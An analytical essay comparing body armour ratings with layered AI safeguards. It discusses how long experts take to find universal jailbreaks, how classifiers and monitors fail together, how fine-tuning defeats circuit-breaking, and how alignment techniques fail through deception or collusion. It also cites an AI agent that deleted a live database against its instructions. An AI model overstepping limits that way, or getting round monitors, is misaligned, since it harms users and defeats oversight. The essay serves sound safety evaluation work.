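A pistol bullet must travel at roughly 200 feet per second to break the skin, so at 2 per cent over the limit the wearer might suffer only a bruise or a shallow wound. At 10 per cent over, the bullet loses more than four-fifths of its energy but still leaves the vest at 458 feet per second, fast enough to kill. At twice the limit, the vest removes only a quarter of the bullet's energy.

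Real fabric probably does worse than this at high speeds, because the yarns break before they stretch over a wide area and so absorb less energy than the formula assumes. Soft armour degrades gracefully only over perhaps the first few per cent above its limit. Beyond that, the wearer is not much better off than someone without a vest.

### Measuring the effort it takes to break an AI safeguard

Someone buying an AI safeguard would want the same two curves. One would show how the chance of a successful attack rises with the attacker's effort. The other would show how much harm the attacker can do after succeeding.

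An attacker's effort might be measured by the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Without its usual classifiers, Astra refused 97.3 per cent of the prompts in the "high risk" biology category. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8 per cent, but OpenAI had designed the prompts to beat its earlier models, so the comparison favours the new model.

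A model with a refusal rate of 97.3 per cent can still be vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2.7 per cent chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 25 attempts and a 94 per cent chance after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because some approaches will never work on a given model and others, once found, work nearly every time. OpenAI therefore also ran a harder test, in which automated attackers adjusted to the model's replies and the model passed only if it withstood every one of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors. A plot of results like these against the number of attempts allowed comes fairly close to the armour tester's curve.

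The time a skilled person needs is another measure of effort, and the best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models, partly by trying to break their safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. By the time of the report, they had found one for every system they had tested.

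An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, but more than seven hours, about forty times as long, with another system released six months later. The institute credits this progress to extra layers of safeguards and quicker repair of jailbreaks.

Progress was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, written for the same institute, Davies (2025) reported that attacks took about five hours for biological misuse, a heavily defended area, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and the institute attributes differences in resistance mostly to how much effort developers put into safeguards.

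The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing of the next model family, GPT-5.6, "often developed within hours".

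| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Later system, released six months on | Biological | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours | OpenAI |

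The later rows of the table cover a different kind of misuse, and the testers' access also differed, so the table does not show that progress stopped in 2026. For GPT-5.6, the testers could see the exact wording of the policy, the monitoring model's written reasoning, and each classifier's verdict as it came. An outsider would have had none of this and would probably have needed longer, but a criminal group is not limited to a few rounds of testing.

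A second set of tests shows the influence of these conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures a model's strength by what it would cost an attacker to break it reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the same family that the British testers had broken in hours. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions, whereas the British testers had inside information, and OpenAI had been repairing the jailbreaks as they were reported.

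Expert time has two weaknesses that V50 does not. Each published time is how long it took to find one jailbreak, rather like the speed of the first bullet to go through. Measuring how long it takes before half of skilled attackers succeed would be expensive, because several teams would have to start afresh on the same system.

The more serious weakness is that jailbreaks can be copied. Everyone who wants to shoot through a vest needs a fast enough bullet, however many people have done it before. But the first attacker may spend seven hours finding a jailbreak, while the second may spend only a few minutes reading about it. This seems to explain the ten-minute result, since the expert in that test used a weakness that was already public. Until the developer repairs the fault, getting past the safeguard takes about as much effort as finding the published method. If the model's weights are public,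 the developer cannot repair the copies people already have.

### What a jailbreak leaves intact

A bullet that gets through armour loses some of its energy on the way. If jailbreaks worked the same way, a model tricked into answering might give a muddled or incomplete answer, and the safeguard would have done some good even though it failed.

OpenAI tested this on GPT-5.6 Sol with the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found. It measured performance on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws. With blocking switched off, Sol succeeded on 83.6 per cent of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0 per cent with it, so the jailbreak left more than 99 per cent of the model's performance intact. A bullet would have to hit a vest at about twelve times the vest's ballistic limit to keep that share of its energy after passing through.

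The British institute found something similar. Its universal jailbreaks produced answers about as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards, and those it found for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's ability on public hacking tests. A novice might still fail to turn a correct answer into an attack, and that difficulty protects the public, but it exists with or without the safeguard.

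### Whether layers make a defence graceful

The plies of a vest fail gradually because each absorbs some of the bullet's energy and leaves less for the next. A soft vest and a rigid plate worn together also share the bullet's energy between them. Developers often describe layered AI safeguards as though layering alone ensured that they too would fail gradually.

A filter that can only pass or block an answer does not weaken the harmful answers it misses. Suppose a company puts three such filters in a row, each of which misses one harmful answer in ten, and suppose for simplicity that their misses are unrelated. One harmful answer in a thousand then gets past all three. That is a hundredth of what a single filter would miss, so the extra filters are well worth having, but a harmful recipe that gets through still contains every step.

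Such a chain is robust and, in a sense, redundant, since the second filter can catch what the first misses, but it does not degrade gracefully. If the harm comes from many small incidents, such as fraudulent emails, this hardly matters, because blocking 999 in 1,000 prevents nearly all of the harm. But if one complete set of instructions would be enough for a catastrophe, a single set that gets through does nearly as much damage as an undefended model would have done.

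Some layers do not add robustness. OpenAI describes a two-stage monitor for GPT-5.6. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower reasoning model checks those for content to block. The second stage receives only what the first passes on, so a harmful answer gets through if either stage misses it. If each caught 95 per cent independently, the pair would catch about 90 per cent. The arrangement is worth building because it saves money and spares innocent users, but it does not provide two barriers. On deliberately difficult examples, the complete monitor caught 94.8 per cent of the biological material and 80.6 per cent of the hacking material.

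OpenAI has a good reply to part of this argument. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI contends that if each one needed its own jailbreak, the model's performance would suffer and the attacker's cost would rise exponentially. It makes a similar case for biology, where a novice would need repeated help troubleshooting laboratory work. On this view, the protection from pass-or-block filters can degrade gracefully over a long task, because an attacker who gets past them on only some steps is left with an incomplete attack.

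Whether the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of steps depends on what happens after a block. In a task of 100 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of passing the filter, an attacker who must start again after any block will finish about once in 38,000 tries. An attacker who can reword the blocked step and carry on needs only about 111 attempts instead of 100 to finish the whole task. Closing accounts moves the attacker from the second situation towards the first, because eleven blocks in one project are hard to explain away.

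A universal jailbreak removes the difficulty because it works at every step, which OpenAI says is why it concentrates on universal ones. In OpenAI's first internal tests of the attack that had barely reduced Sol's performance, the attack completed 10.0 per cent of the CyberGym tasks with the safeguards on, against 83.0 per cent with blocking off. The safeguards stopped most of the work but not all of it, which is about as close to graceful degradation as the published results come. After further changes, the attack completed none. The British testers found other attacks that completed long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to block those before launch, but the institute expected more of the same kind.

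A developer who wants safeguards to fail gracefully has to reduce how much harmful information gets out when they fail. One way is to filter the training data. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence that filtering works without much loss of harmless knowledge, but considers it unclear how precisely developers can target it. A model can also answer risky questions in general terms and leave out the quantities, so that an attacker who gets slightly past its limits receives a slightly fuller answer instead of everything.

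Companies can also respond to suspicious users in stages. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems have flagged as high-risk, and on GPT-5.6 it may restrict an account's access to certain subjects before closing it. A flagged attacker who defeats one classifier still faces a more cautious model. But the company has to recognise the attacker first, and someone who spreads the work over twenty new accounts may never look suspicious enough on any of them to be flagged.

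## What a further layer adds and what it costs

In body armour, what another layer adds depends on whether it shares a load with the other layers, does a different job or substitutes for one of them. People who recommend defence in depth often talk as if every extra layer helped in the same way.

### Sharing a load, dividing the work and backing up

The plies of a soft vest share the load of a bullet's impact. In 2001 the National Institute of Justice knew of no material strong enough for a single-ply vest, so each ply depends on the others. Removing a ply slightly lowers the maximum bullet speed the vest can stop, and adding one usually raises it slightly.

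A plate's ceramic face and fibre backing do different jobs, and neither is much use against a rifle bullet without the other. Some plates also need a soft vest behind them. The National Institute of Justice's *Selection and Application Guide to Ballistic-Resistant Body Armor* (2014) calls this "in-conjunction" armour. The manufacturer designs the plate for one vest and names that vest on the label. The plate may not stop the bullets it is rated for if an officer wears it over a different vest or just a shirt. Testers shoot the vest by itself, at its own rating, and then with the plate, so an officer who takes out the plate still has a working vest.

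Layers back each other up when each could stop the attack alone. Against a pistol bullet, the plate would almost certainly be enough, and if the bullet went through a crack in the plate, the vest would probably stop it. Against a rifle bullet, the plate and vest do different jobs, and the wearer needs both. The same equipment can therefore provide two barriers against one threat and only one against another.

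People usually picture defence in depth as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, an image the British psychologist James Reason made popular in the study of accidents. Each slice has holes in different places, so an accident happens only when the holes line up. The image suits layers that can substitute for one another, but it fits other combinations badly. Practically every bullet would go through a single ply of Kevlar, so a ply is not like a slice with a few holes. And when two layers do different jobs, the failure of either lets the attack through, so the pair is no more reliable than its weaker member.

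Counting layers is therefore a poor way to judge a defence. NIJ told police departments that they could not compare two vests by the number of plies, since manufacturers use different fabrics in different orders. Some vests for prison officers combine plies that stop blades with plies that stop bullets. They have more layers than an ordinary vest and stop more kinds of attack, but may be no better at stopping a bullet.

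### Who recommends layers for AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends defence in depth because every known safeguard sometimes fails. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) takes a similar view from a computer security perspective and treats defence in depth as mainly a matter of using several mechanisms in different parts of a system. The large developers also say they layer their safeguards.

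These recommendations mostly assume that one layer can do another's job. This is true of some layers. If a company checks both a customer's question and the model's answer, either check could stop a request for a nerve agent recipe. Other layers each do only part of the job, and the best experiment on such layers shows both the benefit and the danger of splitting it.

### Filtering and circuit-breaking

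In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how to protect a model whose weights anyone can download. They trained several language models from scratch, all small by current standards at 6.9 billion parameters. For some, they first removed text about biological threats from the training data. The strictest filter discarded any document containing two or more words from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

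Their other main safeguard was circuit-breaking. After a model has learned its material, developers give it further training that scrambles its internal processing of a dangerous subject and leaves the rest alone. The researchers then tested all the models with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself.

Filtering and circuit-breaking worked about equally well against ordinary questions, with little loss of general knowledge. But an attacker who has a model's weights can train it on the missing material. When the researchers tried this, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Circuit-breaking wore off quickly, even when the extra training used encyclopedia text unrelated to the subject.

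Filtering failed a different test. The researchers had an AI system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from summaries of scientific papers, then gave the models each question together with the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models had never learned the answers, but they could read them in the summaries. Models with circuit-breaking mostly failed to give the answer even with the summary provided.

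| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit-breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on biology text | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Sixteen worked examples in the question | Partly resists | Resists better | Resists |
| A passage that contains the answer | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Further training, then the passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The two safeguards together covered more attacks than either alone, which is a good argument for using both. The last row shows the limit of combining them, because that attack got past both. The further training probably removed the circuit-breaking, and the passage then supplied the knowledge that the filter had kept out. Neither layer could make up for the other's failure, so the result is more like a rifle plate worn without its vest than a second slice of Swiss cheese.

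The combined attack may matter less in practice than it seems because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who already has the passage could read it. The danger is greater if a model can infer something new from the passage, and these small models were not built to do that. A more capable model might, and might also infer some of the filtered knowledge without any passage.

A company that keeps its weights secret could even make use of the filter's weakness. It could leave dangerous biology out of the model, keep the material in a separate database, and connect the database only for researchers it had vetted.

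The team also tried a further layer, adding false biology to the training data. They reasoned that a model that had learned false biology would be harder to retrain than one that had learned none, so they had Claude rewrite a collection of papers on weapons-related biology to include errors. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

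### A vest with another ply is a new vest

NIJ's 2001 guide had a rule for this sort of surprise. Manufacturers had to give a certified vest a new model number and submit it for testing if they added or removed any ply, changed the order of plies of different types, altered the stitching, or put the panel in a carrier so loose that it could shift. The testing centre archived the original vest, and officials used it to settle whether a later one was different.

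A vest needs retesting after Kevlar is added, because the number and position of the plies affect how the whole panel behaves, and nobody can be sure of the result without shooting it. Buyers like the idea of adding protection to a vest they already own, and one manufacturer offered this when its Zylon vests began to weaken. But NIJ was wary of inserts generally and preferred a vest that gave its rated protection over the whole area it covered.

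AI developers have at least as much reason to retest. The false biology papers were meant to strengthen a safeguard but often weakened it. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss two teams that removed toxic text from training data, then gave the models safety training, and found that these models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on that text. A new model can also make an old classifier less effective, for example if it phrases its answers in a way that doesn't appear in the classifier's training data.

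The main objection to a rule requiring months of repeat testing before each repair is that it would be too slow. Developers often fix a jailbreak within hours of learning about it, and customers would remain exposed while the tests ran. The safeguards around a chatbot can change every week, far more often than a vest design, which may stay on sale for years.

NIJ's rule suggests an answer because it exempted some changes from retesting. A manufacturer could change the colour of the carrier, move the pockets or reshape the neckline without a new test, and could replace the waterproof cover if the new one kept out water at least as well. AI developers could make a similar distinction. A new model, a new or missing layer, a different order of checks or access to new tools would require fresh attacks by skilled people. After a small repair, developers would only need to rerun every attack on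 file and check that none of them worked again.

That second test is much cheaper for software than for armour. Testing a soft vest under the 2008 standard takes 28 samples, and the laboratory ruins most of them. A developer can run ten thousand old attacks overnight and still have the safeguard in the morning. I would therefore

 apply NIJ's rule to AI safeguards in this looser form, and copy the archive as well. A developer that keeps an exact copy of the system it tested can later show what has changed.

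### Anthropic's classifiers

Early in 2025 Anthropic published a method for building input and output classifiers, which it called constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate many thousands of example conversations, and the classifiers learn from those.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary customer requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

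The input and output classifiers could substitute for each other, but each could also miss a kind of attack. The input classifier could miss a dangerous question if an attacker split it into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a computer program and asked the model to put them together. An output classifier that read only the answer could miss a dangerous one if the attacker had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words.

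The successor, published in January 2026, has a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Running it on all traffic would have taken a lot of computation, so Anthropic put a much lighter check in front of it. This check uses signals from inside the model as it writes, covers every conversation, and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The new system wrongly refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests and added about 1 per cent to the computation required. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

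Anthropic got the better result by replacing two separate views of a conversation with one joint view, not simply by adding layers. Like the first stage of OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6, the cheap check in front saves money but does not provide a second barrier.

### Armour that stays in the locker

The most obvious drawback of more armour is weight. In 2014 NIJ repeated its warning that officers may leave overly heavy vests in the locker. The problem could be large. In the 1987 DuPont survey, fewer than a third of the officers who owned armour wore it, assuming the figures for owning and wearing are both shares of all the officers surveyed.

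Suppose a light vest stops 90 per cent of the shots likely to hit it, and an officer wears it on 80 per cent of shifts. It will stop 72 per cent of those shots overall. A heavier vest that stops 98 per cent but is worn on only half of shifts will stop 49 per cent. These numbers are invented, and NIJ's evidence that excess protection leads officers to leave vests in their lockers is fairly weak. The 2001 guide reports only that people had "alleged" it to be the most common reason for leaving them there.

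Departments can also order officers to wear their vests. By 1997, about 40 per cent of the larger municipal police and sheriff's departments required all field officers to wear them. Another solution is to keep heavy armour for when it is needed. NIJ expected officers to put on rifle plates for a siege and take them off afterwards. Anthropic follows much the same plan by using a first check that takes little compute and running a more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious conversations. Both plans fail if the danger isn't recognised in time, as in an ambush.

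Before adding weight, a department should also look at how officers die while wearing armour. Between 1990 and 1999, 290 American officers were killed while wearing body armour. Of these, 160 died from shots to the head. Another 74 died when a bullet entered above the vest, between its panels or through an armhole. A bullet went through the vest in only 20 cases, and all 20 were rifle bullets. More Kevlar over the chest would probably have saved almost none of the 290, while a better fit might have saved some of the 74. An AI developer whose chat classifier already works well may likewise gain more by protecting a route that has no safeguard than by adding another classifier to the chat.

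### How much the vest itself is worth

NIJ's 2001 guide states that officers who do not routinely wear armour are 14 times as likely to suffer a fatal injury as those who do. The figure comes from a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) study of 50 officers shot in the upper torso by attackers, half of whom died.

| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| No armour | 21 | 7 |
| Armour | 4 | 18 |

The odds of dying were 21 to 7 without armour and 4 to 18 with it. Dividing the first by the second gives 13.5, which the FBI rounded up. The study measured whether officers were wearing armour when they were shot, not whether they wore it routinely, and it excluded shots to the head.

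The figure is also an odds ratio, which differs widely from a ratio of risks when death is common. If a fifth of armoured officers die after a shot to the torso, an odds ratio of 13.5 means that about 77 per cent of unarmoured officers die, which is just under four times the risk. This is close to a later estimate from the research organisation RAND, which the National Institute of Justice quoted in its 2014 guide, that an officer shot in the torso without armour is 3.4 times as likely to die as one wearing it.

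Because the sample was only 50 officers, the odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 54. The FBI's comparison was also observational, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The survivors came from cases that police departments had chosen to submit, and a department may be keener to report a shooting if a vest saved the officer, which would exaggerate the benefit. Still, it is hard to doubt that vests give some benefit, since the mechanism is clear and both estimates show one.

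### Taking more risks behind a safeguard

Protected people may take more chances. In NIJ's 1975 field trial, researchers wanted to know whether vests would make officers calmer with the public or more reckless. The 2001 guide says this question was as important as comfort and durability, but it doesn't report an answer.

By the RAND estimate, a vest cuts the risk of death from a torso shot by a factor of 3.4, so officers wearing one would have to be shot there 3.4 times as often to end up no safer. Some officers may take more risks in a vest, but probably not enough to be shot that much more often. Recklessness would also expose them to more shots to the head, where the vest does not help, so a smaller increase could cancel the benefit.

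With AI, the extra risk is often deliberate. Anthropic's policy made stronger safeguards a condition for releasing more capable models, so a new layer was partly a way to allow the release of something more dangerous. Companies also give an agent wider permissions once they have a monitor for it. This is reasonable if the safeguard is as good as they believe, but if they overestimate it, they may end up with more risk than if they had never built it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn of a related problem with systems that explain their own actions. The explanations can help people check an agent's work, but inaccurate ones may lead people to trust the agent too much.

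### False refusals and complexity

Qi and colleagues also note that extra safeguards may make an agent less useful or more expensive. False refusals tend to add up with each layer. If three filters each wrongly refuse 1 per cent of harmless requests, and mostly different ones, together they will refuse almost 3 per cent.

In a million harmless conversations, an extra 0.38 per cent comes to 3,800 refusals, and 0.05 per cent comes to 500. If ten people in the same period wanted help with a weapon, the better system would still refuse 50 harmless conversations for each attacker, even if it caught all ten.

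Like the vest in the locker, Anthropic's first prototype protected well but was impractical to use. More than 180 people attacked it for over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then built a lighter version, but in a public challenge in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

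A developer can reduce false refusals by blocking a conversation only when two classifiers both flag it, but then an attack gets through if either classifier misses it. A pair of classifiers can be used to catch attacks that one of them misses or to filter out false alarms that one of them raises, but the same pair cannot fully do both at once.

Complexity is harder to measure. Every added part can interact with the others, and fewer people understand the whole. Baracaldo finds that companies scatter their rules across the model's training, its filters, the agent's workflow and the access controls, with no single view of them all. By contrast, a police officer's in-conjunction plate has a label that names the right vest to wear with it. Baracaldo recommends managing the rules from one place, which would help, although a mistake there could affect everything.

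### The case for one strong layer

A developer with a limited budget might do better to spend it all on one strong safeguard. Attackers, unlike accidents, look for holes, and someone skilled enough to get past one weak filter may get past five with little extra effort. Adding more ordinary antivirus software will not keep out a government that knows of a flaw nobody else has found. A single strong defence is also easier to check, because a reviewer can follow one clear argument.

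This argument is convincing where a strong layer exists. Baracaldo describes an AI agent that deleted a company's live database after clear instructions not to change anything. The only safeguard was the instruction, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Without permission to delete data, the agent could not have deleted the database, so that one restriction would have protected it much better than ten more instructions.

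But an access rule needs an exact definition of what it forbids. Developers can define "do not delete this database" exactly, but not "do not flatter a user into a delusion" or "do not help a poisoner", since much of the chemistry a poisoner would ask about is also in school textbooks. For harms like these, developers have only imperfect filters and training, so they must choose between one imperfect layer and several.

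Several weak layers can also detect attacks as well as block them. If a monitor detects only one attempt in five, but an attacker needs ten attempts, the monitor has an 89 per cent chance of detecting at least one, provided its misses are unrelated. The company can then close the account. The figure becomes less reliable the more the misses are related.

Designers can also be wrong about which layer is strong. In 2001 NIJ's guide listed Zylon, a promising new fibre that had, according to its manufacturer, almost twice the tensile strength of the usual Kevlar type. Zylon vests were later found to weaken in use.

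## Layers that fail for the same reason

A police department could not have solved the Zylon problem by ordering vests with more plies, because all the plies weakened together. A ceramic plate over the vest would have been a better precaution, since whatever weakens Zylon is unlikely to weaken ceramic too.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several layers fail for the same reason, even if they are otherwise quite different. For example, a shot to the head misses both the soft vest and the rifle plate, however well each was made.

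### The product rule and its correction

Suppose that each of three layers could stop an attack alone, and that their failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. The chance that an attack gets past all three is then the product of the separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

The three filters from the earlier example each miss 10 per cent of attacks, so 0.1 per cent get through all three if the filters fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

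Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three layers at once. That cause alone lets through 1 per cent of attacks. Each layer also misses 9 per cent for reasons of its own, and these separate failures coincide in only 0.09³ of cases, or about 0.07 per cent. The total is

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

About 1.07 per cent of attacks now get through, nearly eleven times as many as the product rule predicts.

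Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Karl Fleming of General Atomic proposed it in the mid-1970s for nuclear reactor safety systems. Beta is the share of a layer's failures that come from the common cause, here a tenth.

| Number of layers, each missing 10% | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through if beta is a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
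| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

The leak never falls below 1 per cent, however many layers the developer adds. Three layers leak 1.07 per cent, so a fourth could cut the leak by at most 0.07 percentage points, while halving beta would cut it to 0.59 per cent. A developer with three filters would therefore do better to find out what they have in common than to add another.

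The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, when a real one might defeat two out of three. It also needs a value for beta, which reactor engineers can estimate from decades of records on pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable records, so the value of one tenth in this example is only an illustration.

### Attacks that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together without sharing a defect, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose nine attacks in ten are ordinary and each filter misses 5 per cent of them, while the remaining tenth are unusual and each filter misses 55 per cent of those. Each filter then misses 10 per cent of attacks overall. But two filters together let through 3.25 per cent, not the 1 per cent you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates, and three let through about 1.7 per cent instead of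 0.1. Almost all the attacks that get past all three are unusual ones.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this idea to software that one AI model writes and another checks. Let b be the chance that the first model makes a certain kind of mistake on a given task, and t the chance that the second misses it. The average chance that a mistake gets through is

P = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

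E means the average over all tasks, so the first term is the product rule. The covariance Cov(b, t) is positive when tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. It can also be negative if each model is strongest where the other is weakest, and the pair then does better than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the theory in 1985 for programs written by people.

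Ghanem argues that buying the two models from different companies may not help much, because both companies train on much the same public code. An engineering standard for independent checking requires the checkers to have their own methods, managers and budget. Two organisations could meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of models. A tester would measure how often the checker misses the first model's own mistakes and how often it misses similar mistakes planted from elsewhere, then divide the first rate by the second. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and anything higher would indicate a shared blind spot. In the two-filter example, the comparable ratio is 3.25. Ghanem hypothesises that models that write, defend and attack software all fail together, but nobody has yet measured this.

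### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Researchers have tested much more thoroughly whether separately written programs fail independently. In the 1970s some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program, running all the versions at once, and accepting the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, the vote would be far more reliable than any one of them.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million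 more random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

The students had written good programs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and eight programs failed at once in two of those cases.

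Different students had made the same mistakes in the same difficult places. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds numbers. The shared mistakes occurred at both universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of them. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the mistakes came from an unclear specification.

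Supporters of the voting method blamed the result on student programmers and casual methods. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, written at four universities, which had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The researchers had never claimed that voting was useless. By their figures, three of their programs voting together failed about 40 times in a million cases on average, compared with about 700 times for a single program. That is a large improvement, but the figure would have been about one if the failures had been independent.

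### The same task for AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 opening tests and went on to the million cases.

| | Students, 1986 | AI systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
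| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three voting | About 40 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

The AI systems wrote better programs on average, but they gained less from voting because their mistakes were more alike. Even when two programs came from different agents and each failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases in 87 of 158 pairs.

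Most of the trouble came from the specification's requirement to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program made. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases, and the worst group of three on only 419. But a vote cannot correct a mistake that the majority shares. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed on 419 cases. There were only 429 such cases altogether, so the three sets must have been almost identical. These shared failures set a lower limit on the failures that remain after voting, like the 1 per cent in the beta-factor table.

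Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that voting among AI-written programs is useful. Voting helps on average, mostly by avoiding the very bad programs. But a random group of three had a 68 per cent chance of a perfect score, compared with 56 per cent for a random single program, which is a modest gain for three times the work. Every accepted program from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, had a perfect score, so anyone who had known this in advance could have done better than the average vote by picking one of those.

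The experiment covered one small programming problem, and the programs were not safeguards, so we can't use it to estimate how much the failures of real safeguards would overlap. But it is a good reason to doubt that one company's classifier will catch everything another company's model gets wrong.

Some organisations run two programs and treat any disagreement between them as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. A developer could similarly hold back an AI agent's action when two monitors disagree about it. This works well for mistakes that only one of the two makes, but if both make the same mistake, they agree and there is no alarm.

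The researchers in both experiments could measure the overlap because the programs failed often enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence when the claimed failure rate is extremely low, and that informal arguments are too weak to replace one. A tester who ran 1,000 varied attacks against three AI filters that each miss 10 per cent would expect about one to get through all three if the filters were independent, or about eleven if a tenth of their failures had a shared cause. That difference would usually be easy to detect. But to support a claim of one failure in ten billion, the tester would need to run around 30 billion attacks with none getting through.

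### Seven ways of aligning a model

Nobody has even the smaller set of tests for many AI safeguards, particularly those meant to align a model, or give it the aims its developers intend. Some of these alignment techniques are still proposals, and the models that developers most worry about do not exist yet. Dung and Mai therefore compared seven of the techniques using arguments rather than tests.

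They considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique. Developers might be unwilling to use it because it is too expensive or reduces performance too much. AI capabilities might advance very far or in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in its training to pretend to be aligned. Several AI systems might collude against the people overseeing them. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Judging work might be no easier than doing it. And a model might behave well in training but generalise badly to new situations.

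| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that defeat it, out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI model rates answers by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
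| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
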